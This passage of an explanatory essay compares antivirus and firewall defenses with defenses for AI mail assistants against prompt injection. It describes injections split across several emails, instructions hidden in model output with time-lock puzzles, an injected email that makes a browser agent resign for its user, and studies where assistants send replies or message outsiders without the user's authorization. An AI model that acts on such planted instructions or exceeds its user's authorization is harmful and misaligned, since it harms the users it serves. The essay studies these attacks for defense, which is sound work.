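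Cohen also notes that defenders can detect any particular virus and that attackers can evade any particular detector. His sample virus puts the number 1234567 on the first line of each infected file. A scanner can look for that number, but the virus writer can then change it to 123456.

### Rice's theorem

Cohen's result is closely related to a more general theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program computes, and some programs have it while others don't, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as whether it contains a certain word, which a scanner can easily check.

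The usual proof, reproduced in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026), starts from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that this is undecidable. If a detector could determine whether any program ever prints the word "pineapple", it could also solve the halting problem. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M with its output switched off and prints "pineapple" if and only if M finishes. Running the detector on the new program would show whether M finishes, which is undecidable in general, so the detector can't exist.

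Rice's theorem covers the results that programs return, but malware can do harm without returning a result. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove a version for the actions that programs perform. They also show that running a harmful program for long enough will expose it, but that no general procedure can recognize every safe program as safe.

### One virus that no detector gets right

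Cohen proved that every virus detector is wrong about some program. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) showed that for some particular viruses, too, no perfect detector can be written, even by a defender who has a sample.

Chess and White's virus has a replaceable part. When the virus runs, it applies that part to its own code and stops if the result is "true". Otherwise, it spreads a copy in which a random program replaces that part. The random program could be any detector, and that detector is then wrong about the copy that contains it, for the same reason as in Cohen's proof. Every detector therefore gets some form of this one virus wrong, whereas Cohen showed only that every detector gets some virus wrong.

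The proof rules out only detectors that make no mistakes. A scanner could catch every copy of the virus by flagging all programs with this structure. It would also flag some programs that stop without spreading, but Chess and White doubt that any user would object.

In 2003, Diomidis Spinellis studied an easier problem, recognizing a known virus of limited length. He designed a virus that carries a logical formula, a counter and a flag that starts as false. Each new copy tests one combination of true and false values, sets the flag to true if the formula holds, and adds one to the counter. The formula "(A or B) and not A" has four combinations and holds when A is false and B is true, so the flag is true by the time the counter reaches four. For "A and not A", the flag never becomes true, so a program with that formula and a true flag can't be a descendant of the virus.

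A detector that always recognized true descendants could therefore determine whether any such formula can be satisfied. This problem is NP-complete, and nobody knows an algorithm for it that is fast in every case. With 50 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations to try. Spinellis concludes that reliable detection is NP-complete too, although the argument shows only that it is at least that hard. Again, the task becomes easy if a few false positives are allowed, because a scanner can ignore the flag and look for the rest of the virus in time proportional to the length of the file.

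### Why antivirus remained useful

These proofs concern detectors that must be right about every possible program, so they don't imply any minimum error rate on the programs people actually run. Amer and colleagues show this with a filter built from a finite list of the cases that account for, say, 99.9% of what occurs. The filter approves the harmless cases on the list and blocks everything else, so nothing harmful gets through and it blocks a harmless item less than 0.1% of the time. No algorithm can produce the list for every undecidable policy, but people can often classify the cases that matter to them. A company that allows only approved programs on its computers uses much the same method.

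Chess and White consider detection acceptable if it catches every form of a virus that can spread and flags very few innocent programs that exist on someone's computer. A false positive on a program that nobody has written does no harm. Antivirus makers can meet this standard for many cataloged viruses, which is why their products did so well on month-old malware. Chess and White think Cohen's theorem is useful in practice mainly because it lets experts dismiss any claim to detect "all possible viruses known and unknown" without studying it.

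Undecidable questions can also be easy to answer in most cases. *LLMs versus the Halting Problem* (2026) tested how well language models could predict whether programs would finish. The best models were nearly as accurate as specialized analysis tools but much worse at producing valid proofs of their answers.

Restricting what programs can do makes exact answers possible. If every program has to finish within a set number of steps, a scanner can run it for that long and observe the result. Cohen gives the example of a system that can only display files, which no virus can infect because the system can't modify anything. Developers also may not need to predict a program's behavior. Amer and colleagues prove that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on specific actions if it observes every action and can stop it in time. For example, an operating system can refuse every attempt to delete a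 file, even though no scanner can determine from the code of every program whether it will ever make such an attempt.

### Filtering a model's answers by their meaning

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues apply undecidability arguments to filters that stop language models from giving users forbidden content. They begin with Rice's theorem, which implies that no filter can judge every program a model might write by what the program does. They concede that the theorem doesn't technically apply to real systems, because these have limited memory and limited input and output lengths.

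Their next argument does apply to answers of limited length. It makes three assumptions:

- The model can encode its answer using any reversible code that the user describes.
- An encoded version of a forbidden answer is also forbidden if the user can decode it.
- The filter doesn't know which codes the user knows.

Suppose the filter must block a secret PIN but allow "Lunch is at noon". Some cipher turns the PIN into that sentence, and the user might know the cipher, so the filter has to block the sentence too. The same reasoning applies to every other sentence, so the filter must either allow everything or block everything.

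This conclusion goes well beyond what an attacker can easily do. A user who doesn't know the PIN can't choose a code that turns it into a particular innocent sentence. The user would have to use a general method such as encryption, and a filter could block answers that look like gibberish. A filter that also receives the user's request might find the description of the code there. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover such filters.

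The paper also describes an attack that works even if the filter judges each answer correctly. A user can split a forbidden result into permitted parts, request each part in a separate conversation and then combine them. This can work even if the filter allows only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". To find a four-digit PIN, the user asks whether it is above 4999 and keeps halving the remaining range, which takes at most 14 answers. The attack requires a model that cooperates and a user who knows how to combine the parts.

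Glukhov and colleagues considered users who extract content, but an outsider could split an injection in the same way. One email might ask the mail assistant to copy the signed contracts into the project folder, and another might ask it a day later to share that folder with a new supplier. A detector that checks each email separately finds two ordinary office requests. A defense has to keep track of what is in the folder to detect the problem when the assistant is about to share it.

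### A filter that computes less than the model

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a result about filters that run much faster than the model they protect. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve.

As a small example, suppose the puzzle is to start with 2 and square it ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time. The result is 16. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can take a shortcut. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power of 1,024, and dividing 1,024 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 60, leaves a remainder of 4, so the answer is 2⁴, or 16. Real puzzles use numbers too large for anyone to factor and require far more squarings. The proof assumes that nobody without the factors can find the answer much faster than by repeated squaring, even with many computers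 in parallel.

The attacker uses such a puzzle to hide an instruction in a normal-looking message. When a language model writes text, it uses random numbers to choose among likely words. Ball and colleagues replace those numbers with a puzzle and an instruction encrypted with the puzzle's solution. Both look random, so the resulting text resembles any other text the model might have written. The target recovers the numbers from the text, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and follows it. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle can't distinguish the message from a harmless one.

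The theorem also requires harmless prompts to vary enough to leave room for the hidden data. More importantly, it proves only that *some* model can be attacked in this way. Ball and colleagues built their hypothetical model to decode the messages, and they concede that its behavior may be contrived. Developers therefore can't use the result to estimate how many attacks on an ordinary assistant a small detector will miss. The result does rule out a guarantee that a fast filter can protect every model, regardless of how the model works internally.

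Two extensions cover filters that have more computing time than the model. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, no efficient filter can detect the attacker's messages. Filters on the model's answers can also fail, but that proof uses an artificial definition of harm, under which an answer is harmful if it contains a hidden puzzle whose solution is harmful.

Ball and colleagues conclude that developers can't separate a system's intelligence from its judgment. This is an argument for learned resistance, which can use all of the model's computing power. But a model that is able to decode an instruction may still follow it.

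### Running the assistant to find out

Cohen's and Rice's proofs rely on programs with no limit on how long they run. But a mail assistant's context holds a fixed number of tokens, and the harness can cap the length of its answers and the number and duration of its tool calls. If the developer also fixes the random numbers used to choose each token, the assistant always finishes and always does the same thing with the same mailbox. Whether it will forward the contracts after reading an email is then decidable, because the developer can run it on a copy of the mailbox and see.

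The comparison with the halting problem holds only for an idealized agent with unlimited time and memory. Such an agent could carry out any program by keeping notes in files, so no algorithm could always predict what it would eventually do. This limit on prediction doesn't apply if a harness stops the agent after an hour. Amer and colleagues similarly caution that their theorem about harmful messages covers only a recipient that can execute every program exactly and without limits. An agent can be vulnerable to prompt injection without meeting that description.

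Cohen's trick fails here too. An email could contain an instruction to forward the contracts only if the detector would classify the email as harmless. But a detector that works by running the assistant needs more time than the assistant has, so the assistant can't calculate the detector's answer unless the developer gives it the detector as a tool.

Running the assistant in advance takes a lot of work and computation, however. The copy needs realistic versions of every tool and website the assistant might use, and each test takes about as much computation as the real task. If the random numbers aren't fixed, the developer has to repeat the test many times and could still miss a rare failure. It takes less work to run the assistant once and have the harness hold each risky action until something has checked it.

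Testing an assistant on one email doesn't show what it would do with another. *SoK: PIAtlas* (2026) defines the attacker's task as a search through all token sequences of a given length for the one most likely to succeed. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, there are about 10⁵³⁰ sequences of 100 tokens. A computer could in principle check them all, since the number is finite, but no real computer ever will. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that a claim of safety covers every input, so a single input that breaks the system is enough to refute it.

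Testing a defense on a random sample of emails can't show how well it resists attackers, because they don't choose emails at random. Amer and colleagues show that if attackers account for a share α of all uses, succeed with probability σ and cause a loss of at least λ each time, the expected loss per use is at least ασλ. With one attack in 1,000 uses, a 50% success rate and a loss of $10,000, the expected loss is at least $5 per use, even if the defense almost never makes a mistake on ordinary mail.

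### The same sentence in two emails

Even if a developer could run the assistant on every possible email, someone would still have to decide which of its actions were wrong. The sentence "Please send the signed lease to Lena at the address below" is a legitimate instruction if it appears in Ana's email and the worker has told the assistant to do what Ana asks, but it is an injection if it appears in the stranger's email and the worker asked only for a summary. A detector that receives only the sentence must misclassify it in one of these cases.

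The sentence about the lease has no correct label until someone specifies who wrote it and what the worker asked for, and more computing power can't supply that information. This differs from the undecidability in Cohen's proof, where every program either is or isn't a virus, but no algorithm can always determine which.

Researchers have the same difficulty defining prompt injection. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) notes that if every instruction from an outside source counted as an injection, so would "bake at 350°F" in a recipe. It therefore defines an indirect injection by whether the action violates the context. *AgentWatcher* (2026) gives a detector written rules, but several depend on the user's request, such as one about whether an instruction departs from the user's original intent. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) defines an injected instruction as one written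 by an attacker. This works in a benchmark, where the researchers know which text they planted, but messages in a real mailbox aren't labeled by whether an attacker wrote them.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, tested how well models use this context. They wrote 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. In one pair, one email claimed that company policy had already authorized the assistant to send acknowledgments, while the other said that an automated reply would be fine. They paired each email with two user requests. One asked only for a summary, so the assistant should not have replied to the sender, and the other asked it to reply. The table shows how often two models sent an email.

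| Model | Summary requested: neutral email | Summary requested: email claiming authority | Reply requested: neutral email | Reply requested: email claiming authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Although SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama trained to resist injections, it sent far more unauthorized replies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that its training taught it to ignore only typical injection wording, or that the training conflicted with a system message that allowed some actions. The emails in this test asked for little more than a confirmation. Neither model sent anything when tested on more conventional injections.

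Two injection detectors that received only the emails couldn't distinguish the two versions. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, Meta's Prompt Guard scored 0.43 and Prompt Guard 2 scored 0.59. A detector trained on such pairs could probably learn to recognize a claim of authority, but the email alone wouldn't show whether the claim was true.

Models can also treat authorization for one request as covering another, even without an attacker. In a separate test, a colleague emailed to request an internal task, which the user had authorized, and a message to an outsider, which the user had not. GPT-5.2 contacted the outsider in 65% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user added that outside messages needed approval, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped contacting the outsider, and GPT-5.2's rate fell to 12%. Some failures therefore come from unclear instructions,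 which users can correct.

Clear instructions don't help if the assistant can't check a fact they depend on. Suppose the worker allows it to process travel refunds that the department head has approved, and an email states that the head has approved one. The assistant receives the same information whether this is true or a fraudster made it up. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian prove that it must then act with the same probability in both cases. If it pays 30% of the time, it pays 30% of the fraudulent requests and ignores 70% of the real approvals. Changing the probability reduces one error rate and increases the other by the same amount.

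The paper's title claims more than this proof shows. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge that indistinguishable cases may not always exist, because that depends on what the assistant can verify. If it can look up the approval in the company's records, it can tell the two cases apart. They expect unsupervised agents to face more claims they can't check, because attackers can invent an open-ended range of stories and each verification method covers only some of them.

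## Updating signatures, patching at the firewall and retraining models

Every filter makes mistakes, so its maker has to keep repairing it as attackers find new ways through. Antivirus companies add signatures, firewall companies add rules, and model developers retrain their models. These repairs differ in what prompts them, how quickly they arrive and how much damage a mistake can do.

| Repair | Usual trigger | Time to reach users | What the maker can test it on | What a bad update can break |
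|---|---|---|---|---|
| New signature | A sample of new malware | Minutes to hours | A collection of clean files | Harmless files that match, or the computer running the antivirus |
| New firewall rule | News of a flaw in some software | Hours | Recorded web traffic | Requests that match, or the firewall itself |
| Retrained model | Attacks found in testing or in use | Probably weeks | Samples of everything the model does | Any of the model's behavior |

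### Signatures and aging detectors

In the 1990s, antivirus makers mailed new signatures to customers on disk. Later their programs downloaded updates daily, then several times a day. Many products now also check a suspicious file's hash against a database on the maker's server, so a new entry can protect every connected computer within minutes. Faster delivery doesn't help the first victims, because the maker needs a sample of the malware before it can write a signature.

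An antivirus maker can easily test a signature before release by scanning a large collection of harmless files with it, since every match is a false positive. Some mistakes still get through, as in April 2010, when a McAfee update flagged a core Windows XP file as a virus and many computers restarted over and over.

Detectors that learn from examples also need updates, because malware changes. Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues measured this in *TESSERACT* (2019) with about 129,000 Android apps from a three-year period. Published detectors had scored as high as 0.99 out of 1, but researchers had often mixed old and new apps at random, so a detector could be trained on later malware and tested on earlier malware. When the team trained detectors only on older apps and tested them on newer ones, the scores were much lower and tended to decline over time.

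They summarized the decline with a measure called area under time:

AUT = 1/(*N* − 1) · Σ (*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1))/2.

Here *f*(*k*) is the score in the *k*-th test period, and the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. A detector that scores 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in three periods has an AUT of 0.7, while a test in the first period alone would give 0.9. A 2024 extended study by Kan and colleagues covered five years of Android apps and found the same problem. The classifier that Joyce and colleagues trained did well on ordinary malware, but their test ended 12 weeks after the training data, which is too soon to show how the classifier would age.

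A mail assistant's learned resistance can become outdated in the same way, because its weights stay fixed while attackers find new techniques. A developer could measure this by testing an old model each month against injections discovered since its release.

### Blocking attacks until the software is repaired

The proper fix for a flaw in widely used software is a new version, but installing it everywhere takes time. So firewall makers write virtual patches, which are rules that block attacks on the flaw while the software behind the firewall remains unrepaired.

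Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging library Log4j, became public on December 9, 2021. An attacker could take over a server by getting it to log specially formatted text. Cloudflare released firewall rules the next day, and within days attackers were disguising the text to get past such rules. Cloudflare later found attempts dating from December 1, so attackers had at least a week before any firewall maker knew what to block. The first official fix left a related hole open, so Log4j needed a second one.

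Defenders had a head start with React2Shell, a flaw in the popular website-building library React that let anyone run code on a vulnerable server with a single web request. The discoverers reported it privately, and React's developers published it with a patch four days later, on December 3, 2025. By then the big firewall companies had prepared. Cloudflare (2025) had deployed a blocking rule at 5 p.m. GMT on December 2, about 22 hours before the planned announcement. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2025) of December 3 shows that the rule's description was generic at first and mentioned React only after the flaw was public. This was presumably to avoid revealing the flaw early.

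A firewall rule can be released before it protects most customers. Fastly's *CVE-2025-55182 virtual patch enabled by default* (2025) announces that a rule released on December 2 now blocks attacks for all customers of the company's firewall unless they turn it off.

The first bypass came the same night. On sylvie.fyi, one of the two discoverers writes that Cloudflare's firewall blocked their exploit when they tried it on websites that pay for reports of flaws. After about ten hours of looking for another way to write the exploit, they got through by padding the request so that the part that would have triggered the firewall came after the portion it checked. They reported this to Cloudflare before going to bed. Other attackers didn't know the flaw as well and may have needed longer, although Cloudflare observed attempts to exploit it within hours of the announcement.

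Someone else published the first working exploit about 30 hours after the disclosure. The discoverer suspects that firewall rules Amazon published made this happen much sooner, because people working on an exploit told her the rules gave them a big clue. A virtual patch has to describe what it blocks, so publishing it can help attackers. New model weights don't describe the attacks a developer trained against, which is one advantage of retraining.

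Vercel, the company behind the React-based framework Next.js, offered $50,000 for each technique that got past its firewall. It paid $1 million for 20 of them, according to CyberScoop's *Inside Vercel’s sleep-deprived race to contain React2Shell*, though React2Shell's discoverer counts 23. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports 20 firewall updates in 48 hours. All these bypasses concerned one known flaw, and the attack had to follow the strict format that React accepts. The stranger who writes to the mail assistant can use any English sentence that the model understands, so a similar contest would probably find many more bypasses.

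Cloudflare also kept revising its protection. It added a second rule to catch bypasses, then improved that rule in its *WAF Release* (2025) of December 10, a week after the disclosure. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* counts 582 million requests that matched its rules between December 3 and December 11. Many came from scanning tools, some of which security teams use to check their own sites, so the number isn't a count of attacks, and it doesn't show how many attacks got through. Palo Alto Networks found that attacks using the flaw had directly affected more than 60 organizations by mid-December, according to CyberScoop. Even with its rules in place, Cloudflare told customers to patch immediately.

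Website owners faced the same choice again on October 21, 2026, when the developers of the programming language PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together known as PHP2Shell. *PHP2Shell* (Fodor, 2026) dates the first attacks to the same day and recommends using a firewall as temporary protection until the update is installed. HAProxy (2026) was offering firewall protection by early on October 22. According to CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell Virtual Patching* (2026), website owners may have to test their sites with the new version, schedule downtime or wait for a hosting company, and some old systems may have no update available.

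Arghire (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* that more than 22.6 million systems reachable from the internet were potentially affected. Nine days after the release, attackers had taken full control of some Palo Alto Networks firewalls but had not compromised any WordPress site. Virtual patches may have helped protect the WordPress sites, but so may the way WordPress uses PHP. The hijacked firewalls show that a protective product can also contain the flaw. By November 20, Cloudflare (2026) was offering rules against phpAfterShell, another critical PHP flaw.

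### Updates that caused outages

A fast update can do more damage than the attack it is meant to stop. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers new content for detecting attacks on Windows. The content used 21 inputs, but the program that processed it supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program tried to use the missing one. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had crashed 8.5 million computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. CrowdStrike had sent the content to all its customers at once, although it released new versions of the program in stages.

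Cloudflare's outage of December 5, 2025 came from its response to React2Shell. Cloudflare (2025) explains that its firewall held up to 128 KB of each request for checking, while Next.js accepts 1 MB by default. A padded request could exploit that difference, so the company began gradually raising its limit to 1 MB. During the rollout, engineers noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules couldn't handle the larger size, so they switched it off. That second change reached every server within seconds and triggered a years-old programming error. For about 25 minutes, websites accounting for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles returned errors.

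Nothing was wrong with the new rules themselves. The engineers had followed their standard procedure for disabling a rule, but nobody had used it on a rule of that type before. Switching off the testing tool probably seemed the safest step of the repair, because the tool had no effect on customers' traffic.

A longer outage on November 18 had started with an update to a machine-learning classifier that identifies bots. Prince, in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces it to a change in a database's permissions, which led to a faulty configuration file. The software that loaded the file then failed, for reasons unrelated to the classifier's accuracy.

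Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) identifies the speed of configuration changes as the common cause. New software went first to employees and then to a growing share of customers, and a monitoring system could reverse the release automatically. Configuration changes skipped these steps because the company wanted to respond to attackers within seconds. Cloudflare conceded that such speed is "rarely necessary" and planned to release configuration changes in stages too.

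It also planned to let traffic through unscored when a component like the bot classifier fails. For a website, that is often better than an outage. A mail assistant could likewise keep running after its injection detector crashes, but then a stranger's email would reach the model unchecked. The harness could instead stop the assistant from sending anything until the detector works again.

### How OpenAI repairs a browser agent

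In December 2025, OpenAI described how it finds and repairs weaknesses in Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click and type for the user. An automated attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it. The simulator returns everything the agent did, along with the agent's private reasoning, which outside attackers can't see. The attacker then revises the injection and tries again.

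One attack OpenAI found this way used an email with instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to their chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the email and resigned on the user's behalf.

OpenAI then trains the agent against such attacks, prioritizing those that still work. By the time of the post, all Atlas users had a model trained this way. An antivirus maker usually has to wait for a sample of new malware, but OpenAI can start on a fix before anyone has used the attack. It can also imitate attacks it sees in use and train against them. OpenAI gives no figure for how long a cycle takes.

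### Why new weights are harder to test

Suppose a firewall company writes a rule that blocks order notes containing "pineapple". It can run the rule on yesterday's traffic to list every request the rule would have blocked. As long as the firewall keeps working, the rule doesn't affect other requests. If the rule causes trouble, the company can delete it without losing any other protection.

A weight update has no such boundary. In a simple form of training, one step on a practice attack changes the weights by η*g*\*, where *g*\* is the gradient for the desired answer to that attack and η is the step size. Let *g* be the gradient of log π(*y* | *x*), where *x* is some unrelated request and *y* is a possible answer. The step changes the log-probability of that answer by approximately

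η *g*\* · *g*.

The change is zero only if the two gradients are perpendicular, and no developer can guarantee that for every request and answer. So training a model to ignore the stranger's email may slightly change how it writes code or answers a medical question. IH-Challenge, for example, improved resistance but also made chat answers slightly less appealing. Such changes can be too small to matter, but the developer has to test for them. Replaying yesterday's requests isn't enough, because many answers will differ in wording and somebody has to judge which are worse.

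Undoing the update is also less precise. If a new model resists injections better but makes more mistakes in spreadsheets, going back to the old weights also removes the added resistance. The developer can retrain on a different mixture of examples, but that produces another set of weights to test.

A separate classifier is easier to replace. In June 2026, the US government imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. According to Poireault, the government lifted the controls 19 days later, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back with a new classifier aimed at the reported technique. When the classifier blocks a request, the older model Opus 4.8 handles it instead and the user gets a notice.

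The case concerns a jailbreak, not prompt injection, but the repair works the same way for both. The model behind the classifier needs no retraining, so its answers to requests that the classifier allows stay the same. However, Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging.

As an even simpler emergency measure, the company behind the mail assistant can have the harness block all sending to outside addresses within hours of learning about an email that makes the assistant forward files. Like a virtual patch, this leaves the flaw in place but limits what an attacker can do with it. The block is easy to test because it affects only one kind of action, but users lose that feature until the retrained model is ready. OpenAI similarly uses the attacks it finds in Atlas to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions it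 gives the model and other safeguards.

### More attacks but a weaker model

Retraining depends on the quality of the practice attacks, and a larger collection isn't always better. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published tools that train a language model to write injections. They ran both against two small models on 560 practice tasks and saved every attack that worked. PISmith hijacked Qwen3-4B at least once on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working attacks. RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

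The researchers then retrained the models on each collection, either by reinforcement learning or by having them imitate correct answers. They tested each retrained model with three attacks it had not been trained on. One used a fixed set of injections with forged chat markers. In the other two, a language model revised each injection up to about 250 times. The table shows the share of 40 tasks on which the most successful of the three attacks hijacked the model. PIPETTE, in the last row for each model, is the researchers' own tool.

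| Model | Source of practice attacks | Working attacks | Hijacked after reinforcement learning | Hijacked after imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | PISmith | 7,132 | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | PIPETTE | 8,299 | 20.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | RL-Hammer | 1,671 | 25.0% | 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PISmith | 1,783 | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | PIPETTE | 2,112 | 10.0% | 5.0% |

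PISmith collected more attacks than RL-Hammer in both cases but produced the weaker model in three of four comparisons. Most of these differences are tiny, since each of the 40 tasks is worth 2.5 percentage points. Only the first comparison has a large gap, 19 hijacked tasks against 11, and chance could explain part of that. The researchers chose the tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them against the unprotected Qwen3-4B, so the percentages would probably be lower on randomly selected tasks.

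He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once an attacking model finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it can earn its reward by reusing the trick on task after task. Both tools encourage variety, but they do so based on differences in the text. RL-Hammer's developers had found that their attacker satisfied such a check by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

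Retraining also reduced ordinary usefulness. Before retraining, Llama completed 40.2% of a set of tasks that contained no attack, but it completed only 15.5% after learning by imitation from RL-Hammer's attacks. Imitation usually led to fewer hijackings than reinforcement learning, but a model that abandons many tasks has fewer chances to be hijacked.

### A reward for new techniques

PIPETTE's remedy is to reward the attacker for finding techniques it hasn't used before. A language model describes how each successful attack redirects the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software converts the description into a list of numbers, **x**, and approximates it as a combination of known techniques:

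**x** ≈ γ₁**d**₁ + γ₂**d**₂ + … + γ₃₂**d**₃₂.

Each **d** represents one technique, and the method keeps most of the γ values at or near zero, so that a few techniques explain each attack. One of the techniques, for instance, presents the attacker's request as an item on the agent's to-do list. Another language model then grades how fully the known techniques explain a new attack. This gives a score *E* between 0 (unfamiliar) and 1 (fully explained). The extra reward is

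*s*(1 − *E*),

where *s* is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails. A working attack that mostly repeats known techniques, with *E* = 0.9, earns 0.1. One with *E* = 0.2 earns 0.8. The software updates its list of techniques every 25 training steps, so the attacker can't keep earning the reward for the same discovery.

The researchers checked whether this increased variety by measuring how well the techniques in each collection explained the separate set of attacks with forged chat markers. On Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60, while RL-Hammer's leveled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early. On Llama, PIPETTE reached 0.77 and RL-Hammer reached 0.35.

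PIPETTE also changes how the defending model learns. Before each action, the model checks whether the latest tool output contains instructions and whether its planned action serves the user's request. For example, the mail assistant would have to determine that forwarding files isn't part of summarizing email.

The second change addresses a weakness of pass-or-fail grading. An agent that ignores the injection but gives up halfway gets the same zero as one that obeys the attacker. PIPETTE therefore also grades individual tokens. For each token *y* that the model wrote, it computes

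log [ π(*y* | context, "ignore the injection") / π(*y* | context, "follow the injection") ].

The words in quotation marks stand for hints that quote the injected text. If the model was about to forward the contracts, the tokens naming the forwarding tool would be more likely with the second hint, so they would get negative scores. Tokens needed for the summary would tend to get positive scores. The hints exist only during training, when the developer knows which text is the injection.

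With all these changes, Qwen3-4B completed 64.9% of the tasks when not under attack, up from 61.9% before retraining, and Llama completed 41.2%, up from 40.2%. The average success rate of several sets of fixed attacks on AgentDojo fell below 0.5% for both models. The next table shows how often models were hijacked on the 40 selected tasks by the stronger of the two methods that revise injections.

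| Model | Original model | Another trained defense | PIPETTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.5% | 12.5% (Meta-SecAlign) | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.0% | 30.0% (SecOPD) | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.5% | not tested | 10.0% |

OpenAI had already trained GPT-OSS-20B on the instruction hierarchy, yet the attack hijacked it on 37 of the 40 tasks. Meta-SecAlign also kept the success rate of fixed attacks below 1% on average, so it differed from PIPETTE mainly when attackers could adapt. With PIPETTE, Qwen3.6-27B completed the user's task in 90.0% of these attacked cases, down from 97.5%.

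The experiment doesn't prove that variety caused the improvement, because PIPETTE's collection was the largest as well as the most varied, and the tools sampled attacks differently. A cleaner test would train models on equal numbers of attacks that cover different numbers of techniques. The attacker in the final tests was a small model, and one with more computing power might succeed more often. He and colleagues attacked only the original model to collect practice material. To find weaknesses that retraining creates, they would have to attack the new model and repeat the cycle.

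### Variants and techniques

Antivirus makers have long had to distinguish new variants of known malware from new kinds of malware. If they block files by hash, they need a separate entry for every variant. Adding entries may waste space, but it doesn't weaken the existing ones. A signature for code that a whole malware family shares is more efficient because it can catch variants that nobody has collected yet.

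Training examples don't add up in this way. If 6,000 of 7,000 training attacks claim that the user's task is finished, a model trained on random samples of them trains mostly on that claim. It may learn to reject the claim in any wording, as a family signature would, and still follow an injection disguised as a to-do list. Zorz suggests asking how many of the thousands of attacks in a vendor's test were really the same one. A developer could answer by reporting the number of distinct techniques and the success rate for each, and by leaving some techniques out of training to test whether the model still resists them.

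## Proving where a message came from

A spammer can lower the spam score a content filter gives a message by adding innocent words, but this doesn't change which computer sent it. Mail providers have therefore long judged email by its origin as well as its content. The blocklists that listed most of Storm's machines identified them by IP address, the number that identifies a computer on the internet, so a spammer can get around them by switching to another infected computer. Kitterman (2014), in *Sender Policy Framework (SPF) for Authorizing Use of Domains in Email*, expects domain names to be a better basis for a sender's reputation because they change less often. But email was built to let any computer send a message under any domain name, so receivers first needed a way to check the name.

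### Checking one message

Suppose Ana's firm owns the domain `partner.example`. The stranger registers `stranger.example`, sets up a mail server and sends the office worker an email with Ana's address in the From line. Every email also has a second sender address, called the envelope sender, which tells servers where to return undeliverable mail. The stranger puts his own address there.

The worker's mail server runs three checks:

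1. **SPF** (Sender Policy Framework) checks the computer that sent the message. The owner of a domain publishes a list of the computers allowed to send its mail. The worker's server looks up the list for the domain on the envelope, `stranger.example`, and finds the stranger's server on it. The result is a pass.
2. **DKIM** (DomainKeys Identified Mail) checks a signature. The sending server signs the message with a private key and names the domain it is signing for. The worker's server gets the matching public key from that domain's public records. The stranger signed for `stranger.example` with his own key, so this is also a pass.
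3. **DMARC** (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) compares those results with the domain the worker sees. Let *f* be the domain in the From line, *A* the set of domains that passed SPF or DKIM, and org(*d*) the organization's main domain, so that `mail.partner.example` counts as `partner.example`. The message passes if org(*a*) = org(*f*) for at least one *a* in *A*. Here *A* contains only `stranger.example` and *f* is `partner.example`, so the message fails.

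The owner of `partner.example` also publishes a preference for handling failures, which can be "none", "quarantine" or "reject". The current version of the standard, *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)* (Herr and Levine, 2026), lets the receiver decide whether to follow that preference.

The table applies the same checks to six messages.

| Message | SPF passes for | DKIM passes for | From line | DMARC |
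|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana writes from her own account | `partner.example` | `partner.example` | `partner.example` | Pass |
| The stranger forges Ana's address | `stranger.example` | `stranger.example` | `partner.example` | Fail |
| The stranger uses his own address | `stranger.example` | `stranger.example` | `stranger.example` | Pass |
| The stranger breaks into Ana's account | `partner.example` | `partner.example` | `partner.example` | Pass |
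| A forwarding service relays Ana's email | none | `partner.example` | `partner.example` | Pass |
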